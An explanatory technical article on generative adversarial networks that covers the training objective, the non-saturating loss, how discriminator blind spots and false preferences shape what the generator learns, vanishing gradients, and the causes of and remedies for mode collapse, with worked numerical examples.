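# Generative adversarial networks and the exploitation of discriminator quirks: why indirect feedback can yield unrealistic outputs

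## How does a generative adversarial network learn?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new data, most often images, after training on real examples. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which was the leading way to generate realistic images until diffusion models displaced it in the early 2020s.

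The generator learns what real images look like only through the discriminator's scores, without directly comparing its output with a real image. An error in the scores can therefore become an error in the images it generates.

### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs other numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear rule. A network can process images because they are already numbers. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 brightness values, three for each pixel.

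Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. It needs a loss, a formula that reduces the network's performance on some examples to a single number, where lower is usually better. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases slightly. Backpropagation computes all these entries together by working backwards from the loss through the layers. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of examples. GANs also depend on backpropagation to find the gradient with respect to the input, which describes how the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

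For many tasks the loss is easy to write down, but for realistic images it is not. The average squared difference between the pixels of the output and those of a correct picture works badly when many different pictures would be correct. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) gives an example from video, in which a network trained on this loss to predict the next frame of a moving head produced something like an average of the possible frames. The eyes were blurred and the ears had practically vanished. Nobody has a formula for determining whether a set of images is indistinguishable from photographs. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) presents the discriminator as a way around this problem, because it is a second network that learns to make the assessment and, being a network, also supplies a gradient.

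### The two networks

The generator, G, starts from a list of random numbers, z, drawn from a simple distribution such as the bell curve. The randomness lets G produce different images, and G's weights determine which image each z becomes. G therefore defines a probability distribution over images, p_g. The training images are a sample from the distribution of real images, p_data. The aim is to make p_g equal p_data, which means producing each kind of image as often as it occurs in the data, not just producing some that look right.

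The discriminator, D, takes an image x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x came from the real collection. It is an ordinary two-class classifier, and nobody has to label its training images by hand because the program can label each one by its source.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters passing fake currency and the discriminator to police trying to detect it. Competition drives both sides to improve until the fakes are indistinguishable from genuine notes. The comparison misleads in one respect, because the generator receives the discriminator's gradient directly, whereas police do not tell counterfeiters how to correct a banknote. Goodfellow observes in the later tutorial that the discriminator is, in this way, more like a teacher than an adversary.

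### The objective

In the 2014 formulation a single quantity, V, serves both networks:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average. The first average is over real images x from p_data, and the second is over random inputs z from the distribution p_z. G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, and D(G(z)) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that this image is real. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty.

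Here max_D means that training adjusts the discriminator's weights to make V large, which happens when D is near 1 on real images and near 0 on generated ones. Similarly, min_G means that training adjusts the generator's weights to make V small. The generator's weights affect only the second term, which falls as D(G(z)) rises, and not the first term, where the real images appear.

V is about −0.21 for a discriminator that outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.1 for every generated one. It falls to −log 4, or about −1.39, for a discriminator that cannot tell the two apart and outputs 0.5 for everything.

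### One round of training

Training alternates between the two networks. One round of the 2014 algorithm runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of random inputs, turns them into images with the generator, and draws an equal number of real images from the collection.
2. It scores all of them with the discriminator, computes V, and moves the discriminator's weights one step in the direction that raises V. The generator's weights stay as they are.
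3. It draws a fresh batch of random inputs, generates images from them and scores these with the updated discriminator.
4. It moves the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowers V, this time leaving the discriminator alone. Backpropagation passes through the discriminator first, to find how a change in each pixel would alter the score, and then through the generator, to find which changes in its weights would alter the pixels accordingly.

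No real image enters the last two steps.

The algorithm allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting, where a network fits the particular training examples instead of what they have in common. With too little discriminator training, the generator may start turning many different random inputs into the same image, a failure now known as mode collapse. Only the generator is useful after training, so Karras and colleagues describe the discriminator as an "adaptive loss function" to discard at that point.

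### The loss used in practice

Step 4 works poorly as it stands. Early in training, the generated images are obviously fake, so the discriminator rejects them with near certainty and the generator's loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), becomes almost flat. This is called saturation. A discriminator normally computes a raw score and maps it to the range from 0 to 1 with a standard S-shaped function. For that function, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score has size D. If an image gets D = 0.01, the slope is only 0.01, so the generator gets very little guidance at the stage when its images need the most correction.

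Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Both objectives push D(G(z)) upwards and have the same resting point, but the slope of the new loss has size 1 − D. For the same bad image the slope is 0.99, about a hundred times as steep as the old one. Goodfellow acknowledges that the motivation for this "non-saturating loss" is heuristic: it gives each network a strong gradient when that network is losing. The two networks no longer optimise a single shared quantity, so the theory below does not describe the new game exactly. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, still includes the loss in the standard training recipe, and some of the newest image generators also use it.

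### Why the ideal game ends in a match

The theoretical case for GANs starts by holding the generator fixed and asking for the best possible discriminator. A single image x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the value that makes this largest:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If a kind of image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the discriminator's best output for it is 0.75, and if it is equally common in both, the best output is 0.5. The optimal discriminator thus encodes the ratio between the two distributions at every point.

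Goodfellow and colleagues then substitute this optimal discriminator into V. The result depends only on the generator and equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. That divergence measures how far two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The lowest value the generator can reach is therefore −log 4, which requires p_g to equal p_data. At that point the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere. A generator that produced one flawless photograph repeatedly would not reach this minimum, because that photograph would be far more common among generated images than among real ones, and the optimal discriminator would score it near zero.

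The proof that training arrives at this point rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, meaning they can represent any function, while a real network can represent only some. It also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every change to the generator, while the actual algorithm takes only one step. Finally, it assumes that small updates are made directly to the distribution p_g. The problem is convex in p_g, like a bowl with a single lowest point, but actual training changes the network's weights, and the problem is not convex in those. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to how well such networks perform in practice. Two years later, Goodfellow still knew of no theoretical argument that GANs built from deep networks should converge, or that they should not. He adds in the tutorial that a discriminator learns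 its ratio from examples, so it can overfit or underfit like any other classifier.

Even the ideal result determines only the distribution of the images, not which random input should produce which image. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many generators satisfy it equally well, and identifies the resulting drift from one generator to another as a key reason why GANs are hard to train.

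The assumption that the discriminator reaches its optimum matters most for image quality. A discriminator that falls short of its optimum scores some images higher or lower than their realism warrants, and the generator learns from those scores. Any such scoring error is a discriminator quirk.

### Model families and datasets

A few GAN models recur in the literature. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, which turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image using convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position. ProGAN, by Karras and colleagues, begins training at 4 by 4 pixels and adds layers to both networks until the images measure 1,024 by 1,024. Its successor, StyleGAN, first converts the random input into an intermediate list of numbers that controls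 pose and shape in the early layers and colour and fine detail in the later ones. BigGAN extended GANs from narrow subjects such as faces or bedrooms to the wide variety of images in ImageNet.

The version of ImageNet generally used for image generators contains photographs of objects and animals in 1,000 classes. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Karras and colleagues made a higher-quality version of CelebA. FFHQ contains 70,000 face photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Researchers usually report results on such collections as a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of the features that a pretrained network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better.

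### GANs in late 2026

Diffusion models and the closely related flow models now lead image generation. Both turn random noise into an image over repeated passes through a network trained without a discriminator. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, attribute these models' success to stable training, better coverage of the variety in the data and more flexible control over the output. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes GANs as "no longer the frontier paradigm" and notes a growing number of hybrids, in which one model plans the content of an image piece by piece and a diffusion or flow model renders it.

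Discriminators remain in use because they help developers build fast image generators. A GAN makes an image in one pass through its generator, whereas the original diffusion method took 1,000 steps and its faster descendants, according to Mao and colleagues, still take tens. Developers therefore compress slow diffusion models into one-step generators, often training these against a discriminator. As is typical, *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) combines an adversarial loss with another objective. It trains its discriminator with the 2014 loss on images with added noise.

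In most such systems the adversarial loss supplements other losses, but it can also be the only one. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) turned a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator using only the non-saturating adversarial loss of 2014. The one-step model achieved a better FID than the original multi-step model. One-step generators can also be trained without a discriminator at any stage. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a generator first to remove noise from images and then to match the distribution of real images in the feature spaces of fixed, pretrained networks. The generator reached an FID of 1.19 on ImageNet in a single pass.

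## What does the generator find out from the discriminator, and what does it miss?

The generator's weights change only according to the slope of the discriminator's score at images the generator has just produced. Writing out this update shows which properties of real images can influence the generator.

### The update, term by term

Let θ_j be one of the generator's weights and x = G(z) the image it makes from the random input z. The image is a list of brightness values x_1, x_2 and so on. A small change in θ_j alters many of these values at once, and each alteration shifts the discriminator's score a little. The chain rule of calculus adds up the shifts. For the non-saturating loss, under which the generator raises log D, the result is

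∂ log D(x) / ∂θ_j = Σ_i (∂ log D(x) / ∂x_i) × (∂x_i / ∂θ_j)

Σ_i sums over all the brightness values. The factor ∂ log D(x) / ∂x_i comes from the discriminator and is the rate at which log D changes with the brightness value x_i. The factor ∂x_i / ∂θ_j comes from the generator and is the rate at which x_i changes with the weight θ_j. The training program averages the sum over a batch of random inputs and uses the average to move θ_j a small step.

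Because D is the sigmoid of a raw score s, the discriminator's factor, ∂ log D / ∂x_i, equals (1 − D) × ∂s / ∂x_i. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* that a multiplier such as 1 − D affects only how far the image moves, while the slopes of s determine the direction. Switching from the original loss to the non-saturating one changed the multiplier but not the direction.

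Real images do not appear in the formula and influence the slopes only through the discriminator's weights. Goodfellow likens the process to "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for them. A GAN is unusual because the generator receives the slope of the reward as well as its value, and because the reward keeps changing as the discriminator trains.

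If correcting a defect would leave the discriminator's score unchanged, the correction contributes zero to the sum in the formula, however bad the image looks to a person. The defect may still change as a side effect, since one weight usually influences many parts of an image, but the feedback does not direct that change towards the right value.

The generator's update also leaves out the discriminator's dependence on the generator, as Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) show in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*. The theory of the ideal game assumes a discriminator that is optimal for the current generator and would therefore change whenever the generator changed. The actual update holds the discriminator fixed, so it adjusts the generator to improve its score under the current discriminator, without accounting for how the discriminator will change in the next round.

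### Separating images is not the same as grading them

The discriminator trains on two labels, real and generated. A generated face with slightly uneven skin and one with three eyes get the same label, and the loss falls as either score moves towards zero. In theory, an ideal discriminator's score measures exactly how common an image is among real images relative to generated ones, not how good it looks.

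In practice, discriminators do not reliably produce even that ratio. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, note that the outputs of well-trained classifiers are typically a poor guide to how confident the classification should be. A discriminator may therefore separate new photographs from new generated images very accurately while its scores barely reflect visual quality. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) labelled ProGAN's outputs as normal or visibly defective and found that the discriminator's scores for the two groups overlapped.

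A discriminator that ranks finished images badly could still show the generator how to improve each one, because the generator uses the gradient of the score and not its absolute level. The feedback fails when the gradient points in the wrong direction, or when it is zero even though the image needs correcting.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose that an image has only two features, a and b, and that every real image lies at a = 1, b = 1. The generator starts at (0, 0) and has one weight for each feature, so it can set them independently. The discriminator computes its score from a alone:

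D = sigmoid(4(a − 0.5))

The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and here the raw score s is 4(a − 0.5). The slope of log D with respect to a is 4(1 − D), and the slope with respect to b is always zero.

| Image | a | b | D | Slope of log D in a | Slope of log D in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, at the start | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Real | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Generated, past the real value | 2 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0 |

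This discriminator classifies well, giving the generated image a 12 per cent probability of being real and the real image 88 per cent. But the slope of its score in a is still positive at the real value, so the score wrongly keeps rising as a increases beyond it. If the discriminator stays fixed and each step is 0.1 times the slope, the generator reaches a = 1 after six steps and passes it on the seventh. The slope then flattens, and the generator takes roughly 250 more steps to reach a = 2, where the image scores 99.8 per cent, higher than any real image.

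Meanwhile, b stays at 0. The generated images differ from the real ones in b as much as they first did in a, but the discriminator has a blind spot for b, so the difference does not affect the score.

Updating the discriminator can correct the error in a but not the error in b. With generated images at a = 2 and real ones at a = 1, the labels now favour a score that falls as a rises, such as D = sigmoid(−4(a − 1.5)). The generated image's score drops to 0.12, and a slope of −3.5 pushes the image back towards the real value. A GAN normally updates its discriminator in every round, so an overshoot would rarely reach a = 2. No update can correct b, because b is not one of this discriminator's inputs. Once the generated images reach a = 1, the discriminator cannot tell the two collections apart. Its best output is then 0.5 everywhere, just as it would be if the generated images matched the real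 ones. Every slope is zero, so training can settle at (1, 0) with b still wrong in every image.

The game may not settle there. Goodfellow analyzes an even simpler game, in which one player changes x to lower the product xy while the other changes y to raise it. He finds that when both players move simultaneously in very small steps, x and y circle the equilibrium. In the two-feature game, a could likewise oscillate around 1 while b stays at 0.

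Training tends to correct a false preference in the discriminator, because the generator moves towards the images that score too highly and the next batch then includes those images with the label "generated". This correction happens only while the discriminator continues to train. A blind spot does not draw the generator towards particular images in this way, so evidence of it may be present in every batch, as it is here, without having any effect.

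Unlike the one in the example, a real discriminator takes in every pixel, so its blind spots must come from limited capacity, too little training or the way its layers process an image. Something like these blind spots does seem to survive training. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) found artifacts, often invisible to people, in most or all of the images from a given generator. Classifiers trained on images from a few generators could reliably detect images from other generators with the same architecture and training data. When new generators also had to fool such a classifier, new classifiers trained on images from a few of them could again detect the rest. The generated images therefore differed from real ones in consistent ways that a network could learn. This doesn't prove that the original discriminators missed the differences,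 because they may have detected them while the generators were unable to remove them.

### What the score does away from the training images

The formula in the example was chosen to produce a false preference, but training does not rule one out in a real discriminator. Franceschi and colleagues prove that if two discriminators agree on every training image, real and generated, they have the same loss, whatever they output elsewhere. The slope at an image depends on the scores at neighbouring points, so the loss alone does not determine the slope, even at the training images. If an optimal discriminator exists, infinitely many do, and some have slopes that are zero or give the generator no useful information. Goodfellow similarly notes that the optimal discriminator has "undefined behavior" at points that never occur in training.

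In a real network, the scores between training examples depend on the architecture. A network with ordinary layers cannot set each image's score independently, because changing a weight to fit one image also changes the scores of similar images. Franceschi and colleagues analysed discriminators in the limit of very wide layers, where the mathematics becomes tractable. They showed that training with small steps gives a single well-defined score over the whole space, and that this score has a slope almost everywhere.

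The discriminator's architecture can also do harm. In one experiment, the target was eight clusters of points arranged evenly around a centre, and the generated points moved directly along the discriminator's slopes, with no generator network in between. Discriminators whose layers lacked biases, the constants a layer normally adds to its weighted sums, performed worse than those with them. Their scores formed abrupt streaks pointing towards the origin, which disturbed the movement of the generated points. The streaks were a quirk of the discriminator, not a feature of the target. They appeared because a network of this type without biases is not smooth at zero.

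Image classifiers also tend to extrapolate linearly. Goodfellow warns that they can give extremely confident answers for inputs unlike their training examples, especially inputs designed to mislead them. The raw score in the two-feature example extrapolates this way, rising from 2 at the real images to 6 at a = 2, where no training image has appeared yet.

### Would a direct comparison be better?

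Goodfellow and colleagues listed it as a possible advantage of their method that the generator receives only gradients passed through the discriminator, so parts of the training images "are not copied directly into the generator's parameters". Goodfellow later made the stronger claim that this makes GANs resistant to overfitting. The 2014 paper printed generated images beside the nearest training examples as evidence that the generator had not memorised the training data.

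Learning only from the discriminator's feedback makes it harder for the generator to copy training photographs, but does not rule it out. In the ideal theory, a generator trained on a finite collection reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing that collection. A discriminator that gave high scores to individual training photographs could, in principle, guide the generator to them one by one.

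An alternative is to compare the output with a real image, pixel by pixel. In the two-feature example, a direct loss would be (a − 1)² + (b − 1)². At (0, 0) its slope is −2 in both features, so lowering the loss corrects both. At (2, 1) the slope in a is +2, so lowering the loss moves a back towards 1. The loss increases with errors in b as well as a, penalizes overshooting, and has its only minimum at the real image.

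This works because the example has one correct answer. Suppose instead that real images lie equally often at (1, 1) and (3, 1), and that nothing in the generator's input indicates which is wanted. The output with the lowest average squared error is then (2, 1), where no real image lies. In photographs such an average looks blurred, as it did in the predicted video frames of a moving head. Goodfellow's tutorial shows that adding a discriminator helps with the similar task of enlarging a small photograph, because the network can then produce one sharp possibility instead of an average of many. In the example here, a discriminator could learn to give (2, 1) a low score, since no real image lies there.

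Pixel distance is also a poor measure of visual similarity. Schäfer and colleagues ask the reader to rank three pairs of images by pixel distance. The images in the closest pair are identical, and those in the most distant pair differ only by a tiny warping that is barely visible but shifts edges onto different pixels. A loss based on pixel distance would penalise this warping heavily.

Using a discriminator instead of a pixel loss trades blur, which is easy to predict, for faults that are harder to predict because they depend on the network and change during training. The trade was clearly worthwhile for producing sharp images.

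### When the discriminator is too good

If blind spots come from a weak discriminator, training it longer or making it larger helps up to a point. But a discriminator that perfectly separates real from generated samples can leave the generator with no usable gradient.

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) attribute this to the geometry of images. DCGAN makes each image from only 100 random numbers, so its images lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions within a space of 12,288, one for each brightness value. Real photographs also appear to occupy a very thin part of that space. Two such surfaces, like two curves in a room, may cross but will almost never run exactly along each other. A discriminator can then output 1 for practically every real image and 0 for practically every generated one, and can stay constant in a small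 region around each. Where the score is constant, its slope is zero, so every product in the chain-rule sum is zero too.

This remains true however close the two surfaces are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the ideal generator minimises, stays at its maximum of log 2 whether the images are terrible or nearly perfect, so it doesn't measure the generator's progress.

The two-feature example shows how the original and non-saturating losses behave as the discriminator approaches perfection. Further training would make the score steeper, replacing the 4 in the formula with a larger number, k. For the generated image at a = 0, the values are as follows.

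| k | D | Slope of log(1 − D) in a | Slope of log D in a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.48 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | −0.0009 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.000000002 | −0.00000008 | 40 |

Under the original loss, the generator's gradient practically disappears, an extreme form of saturation called the vanishing gradient problem. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grows instead. In this example it still points in the right direction because the raw score is linear, but this isn't guaranteed in a real network.

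Arjovsky and Bottou observed both effects in DCGAN. They stopped training after 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator's images were very good. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew quickly and became noisier, and updates based on it made the images noticeably worse. Their proof that such updates can have infinite variance assumes that errors in the discriminator's score are unrelated to errors in its slope, an assumption they concede is too strong.

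Google gives a simplified version of this result in its GAN course material, stating that an optimal discriminator "doesn't provide enough information for the generator to make progress". Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) argue in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that this applies less to the GANs people train, because the vanishing gradient comes from the original loss, which few implementations use. They tested the non-saturating loss on real data lying along one line, with the generated data starting on a parallel line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient in this case, yet the generator moved its line onto the real one. The gradient did not vanish with five discriminator updates per generator update. With 100, the results were worse than with 1, 5 or 10, so too much discriminator training did some harm even under this loss.

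Goodfellow argued in 2016 that developers should change the loss rather than limit the discriminator, because only an optimal discriminator correctly estimates the ratio of the two distributions. He acknowledged that extra discriminator steps did not usually bring a clear improvement. Franceschi and colleagues add that a constant divergence does not imply a zero gradient, because the generator's update treats the discriminator as fixed and follows its slopes, which depend on its architecture.

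These positions can be reconciled because Arjovsky and Bottou prove that perfect discriminators with zero slope exist, but not that a few steps of training will produce one. Ordinary GAN training stops well short of a perfect discriminator, so a gradient remains. Its usefulness to the generator then depends on whether it points towards real images.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the discriminator's gradient may not point the generator toward real images. If a discriminator can take any value at any point, its best output for an image depends only on how common that exact image is among the real and generated ones. Its gradient can therefore be large and still give no indication of where other real images are. Zhou and colleagues call this gradient uninformativeness, and it can occur even when no gradient vanishes. They suggest limiting how steeply the score may change, as the Wasserstein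 loss and gradient penalties do, because this ties the scores of distant images together. Complete freedom is an extreme assumption for a neural network, but a very large discriminator tends toward it.

Arjovsky and Bottou also describe how a remedy for vanishing gradients could lead the generator to exploit the discriminator. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs blurs the two surfaces until they overlap, which restores a gradient. But if the generator's gradient is still computed on its clean images, the discriminator isn't penalized for misjudging them, because they make up a vanishingly small share of the noisy images it trains on. The generator, meanwhile, improves its score on exactly those clean images. They therefore expect it to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to mislead a classifier, and "lousy meaningless samples" that score well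 without being realistic. This prediction applies to one training scheme, and adding noise to the generator's images as well avoids the problem.

### Differences that no viewer can see

The usual worry is that a discriminator has blind spots, but Schäfer and colleagues worry that an unrestricted one reacts to too much. It can penalize errors that no person would notice, or give high scores to the individual training photographs and low scores to everything else. Either way it can always beat the generator, so its scores no longer distinguish a good generator from a bad one. Restricting the discriminator means requiring it to give similar images similar scores, but nobody has the measure of visual similarity this requires. Gradient penalties generally rely on pixel distance, which fails in the way the warped pair shows. Schäfer and colleagues call this the GAN-dilemma and conclude that the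 theory of optimal discriminators cannot explain why GANs produce good images.

Their own explanation is implicit competitive regularization, in which training both networks at once can hold them at points where neither would stay if it trained alone against a fixed opponent. They illustrate it with a game in which one player chooses x to minimize x² + 10xy + y² and the other, representing the discriminator, chooses y to maximize it. For any fixed x, the second player can raise the value without limit by increasing y. When both move together, with a step size of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, they spiral into (0, 0), even though it is the worst nearby choice for the second player. With step sizes of 0.03 each, they move away from that point slowly, and with 0.01 for x and 0.09 for y, they diverge rapidly. The point is stable only if the second player learns slowly enough relative to the first.

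Schäfer and colleagues found similar behaviour in a real GAN, which they trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST until its output looked good. When they then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, the discriminator's loss quickly dropped to near zero. When they kept training both, the loss stayed roughly stable. The overtrained discriminator separated the images almost perfectly but was much easier to fool. When they froze it and briefly trained the generator against it, its loss shot up within a few steps. The loss rose only slowly when they trained the generator against the earlier discriminator.

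To link stability to image quality, they need the further hypothesis that a discriminator learns to detect a defect faster the more visible it is to people. If so, joint training would favour generators whose remaining defects are hard to see, because the discriminator improves slowly against those generators. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using generators whose training they had stopped at different stages. New discriminators eventually reached near-perfect accuracy against all of them, but took longer against the generators with better inception scores, an automatic measure of image quality based on a pretrained classifier.

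The result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not settle it. Schäfer and colleagues leave a thorough test to others, and they measure quality with a neural network rather than human viewers, so the experiment compares one network's outputs with another's. A training method designed to strengthen the effect provides some indirect support, because it used no gradient penalty and gave the best inception score of the combinations they tried.

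On this account, a discriminator is useful partly because it is slow to react to fine details. The generator learns to produce images that look real to a neural network, which is a rough stand-in for a human viewer. Where the network and the viewer disagree, GANs should leave defects that a person spots at once but a network is slow to learn to detect.

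## Why do generators often repeat a few outputs?

A generator can raise its score by producing fewer kinds of image, without adding visible defects to any of them. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in a distribution, and each digit in a collection of handwritten digits forms at least one. A generator with mode collapse turns many random inputs into nearly the same image and may leave some modes out entirely. In 2016 Goodfellow called mode collapse probably the most important problem for GAN researchers to address. Complete collapse, in which every input produces the same image, was rare, but partial collapse was common. A generator might repeat the same colours and textures or produce many views of the same dog.

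### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Each update holds the discriminator fixed, so the generator's objective is the average score of its images, which is highest when every image gets the top score. The best generator for a fixed discriminator therefore produces only the image that the discriminator scores as most real. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point this out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* and describe each ordinary generator update as "a partial collapse" towards that single output.

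This holds even for a discriminator without blind spots or false preferences. Suppose real images come in two equally common kinds, A and B, and the generator draws both perfectly. The optimal discriminator from the 2014 theory then gives these scores.

| Generator's current output | Score for A | Score for B | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.42 | 0.63 | Only B |
| Only B | 1.00 | 0.33 | Only A |
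| Only A | 0.33 | 1.00 | Only B |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any mixture |

In the first row, the discriminator's scores correctly reflect a shortage of kind B images. Shifting a few per cent of the output from A to B would help, and many such shifts, each followed by a discriminator update, would bring the mixture to half and half. A generator that switches entirely to B overshoots and then alternates between the two kinds. The scores were accurate for the old mixture but went out of date as the generator changed. Even at the correct mixture, the current scores don't keep the generator there, because every other mixture would score equally well until the next discriminator update.

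### The order of play

Goodfellow explains collapse through the order of the two operations in the objective. In min_G max_D V, the generator's distribution is fixed first, and the discriminator then assigns the best possible scores. A generator that omits kind B does badly because those scores will reflect the omission. In max_D min_G V, the discriminator's scores are fixed first, and the generator can then map every random input to the highest-scoring image. In the two-kind example, the discriminator's safest choice in this reversed game is to score both kinds 0.5. The generator then does equally well with A alone, B alone or any mixture, so the reversed game never requires variety.

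Actual training alternates between updating the two networks and does not clearly follow either order. Goodfellow writes that developers hope it will behave like the first game, but it often behaves like the second.

Another possible explanation is the quantity that the generator minimises. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) lists among the possible causes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that penalises implausible outputs heavily and missing ones only mildly. Goodfellow had already argued against such explanations, because GANs trained to approximate the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises omissions heavily, also collapsed, and generators often kept fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour. Whatever divergence the discriminator approximates, a kind of image that the generator doesn't produce can affect its update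 only through the discriminator's slopes at the images it does produce.

### Cycling around a ring

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on a small artificial dataset of points in eight tight clusters evenly spaced around a circle. A standard GAN's generator put nearly all its points into one cluster at a time. As the discriminator learned to reject those points, the generator moved to another cluster, and it never settled.

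Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2018), in *On catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined the discriminator's slopes during a similar experiment. The discriminator gave higher scores to points further from the current generated ones, whether or not any real data lay there, and some empty regions scored higher than real clusters. It had also stopped rejecting outputs from places the generator had occupied earlier, because those outputs no longer appeared in its training batches. This loss of earlier learning, called catastrophic forgetting, let the generator return to its old outputs. After 10,500 iterations, both networks closely resembled their versions from 3,000 iterations before. Every batch contained real points from all eight clusters, so a shortage of real examples cannot explain the cycle.

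### Anticipating the discriminator's reply

If generators collapse because their updates ignore the discriminator's reply, then including the reply should reduce collapse. Metz and colleagues tested this with a method called unrolling. Before each generator update, the program simulates K training steps of the discriminator and scores the generator against the result, θ_D^K, where θ_D stands for the discriminator's weights. The gradient for the generator's weights, θ_G, then has two parts:

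dV/dθ_G = ∂V/∂θ_G + (∂V/∂θ_D^K) × (dθ_D^K/dθ_G)

The first part is the ordinary gradient, with the discriminator held fixed. The second part describes how the simulated discriminator would change in response to the generator. If the generator moves towards a single output, the simulated discriminator lowers its score for that output, so the generator gains less from the move. After the update, the program discards the simulated steps and trains the real discriminator as usual.

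With ten unrolling steps, the generator's outputs quickly spread over all eight clusters of the ring. A larger test used images made by stacking three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A separate digit classifier counted how many combinations appeared among 25,600 generated images.

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
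|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

The differences between zero and one unrolling steps are within the margin of error, but the gains from ten steps with the smaller discriminator far exceed it. Metz and colleagues chose small networks because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

Unrolling gives the generator a better-trained discriminator to learn from and also adds the second part of the gradient. To separate these effects, Metz and colleagues removed the second part in some runs on the ring. Three unrolling steps were enough with or without it. They then updated the generator five times for each discriminator update, so that the discriminator lagged behind. Training now needed five unrolling steps with the second part and ten without it. Anticipating the discriminator's response therefore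 helped only when the discriminator lagged behind, and some of the benefit of unrolling came from extra discriminator training.

In another experiment, they trained the generator against a group of five discriminators saved at different times. Training became less stable as the intervals between them grew and the older ones became more out of date. They suggest that the generator exploited regions where the older discriminators scored samples inaccurately and could not be corrected because they were frozen.

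### Other routes to collapse

Later research identified causes that do not depend on cycling. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) proves that the original loss has exponentially many "bad basins", regions of the generator's loss where training can get stuck with modes missing. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains this through the discriminator's decision boundary, which divides the images it scores as real from those it scores as generated. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator only has to move its images just across it, and they can all cross at the same place. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on the stacked digits with two losses and identical gradient penalties. Networks trained with the original loss produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations,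 while those trained with a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image against a real one, produced all 1,000.

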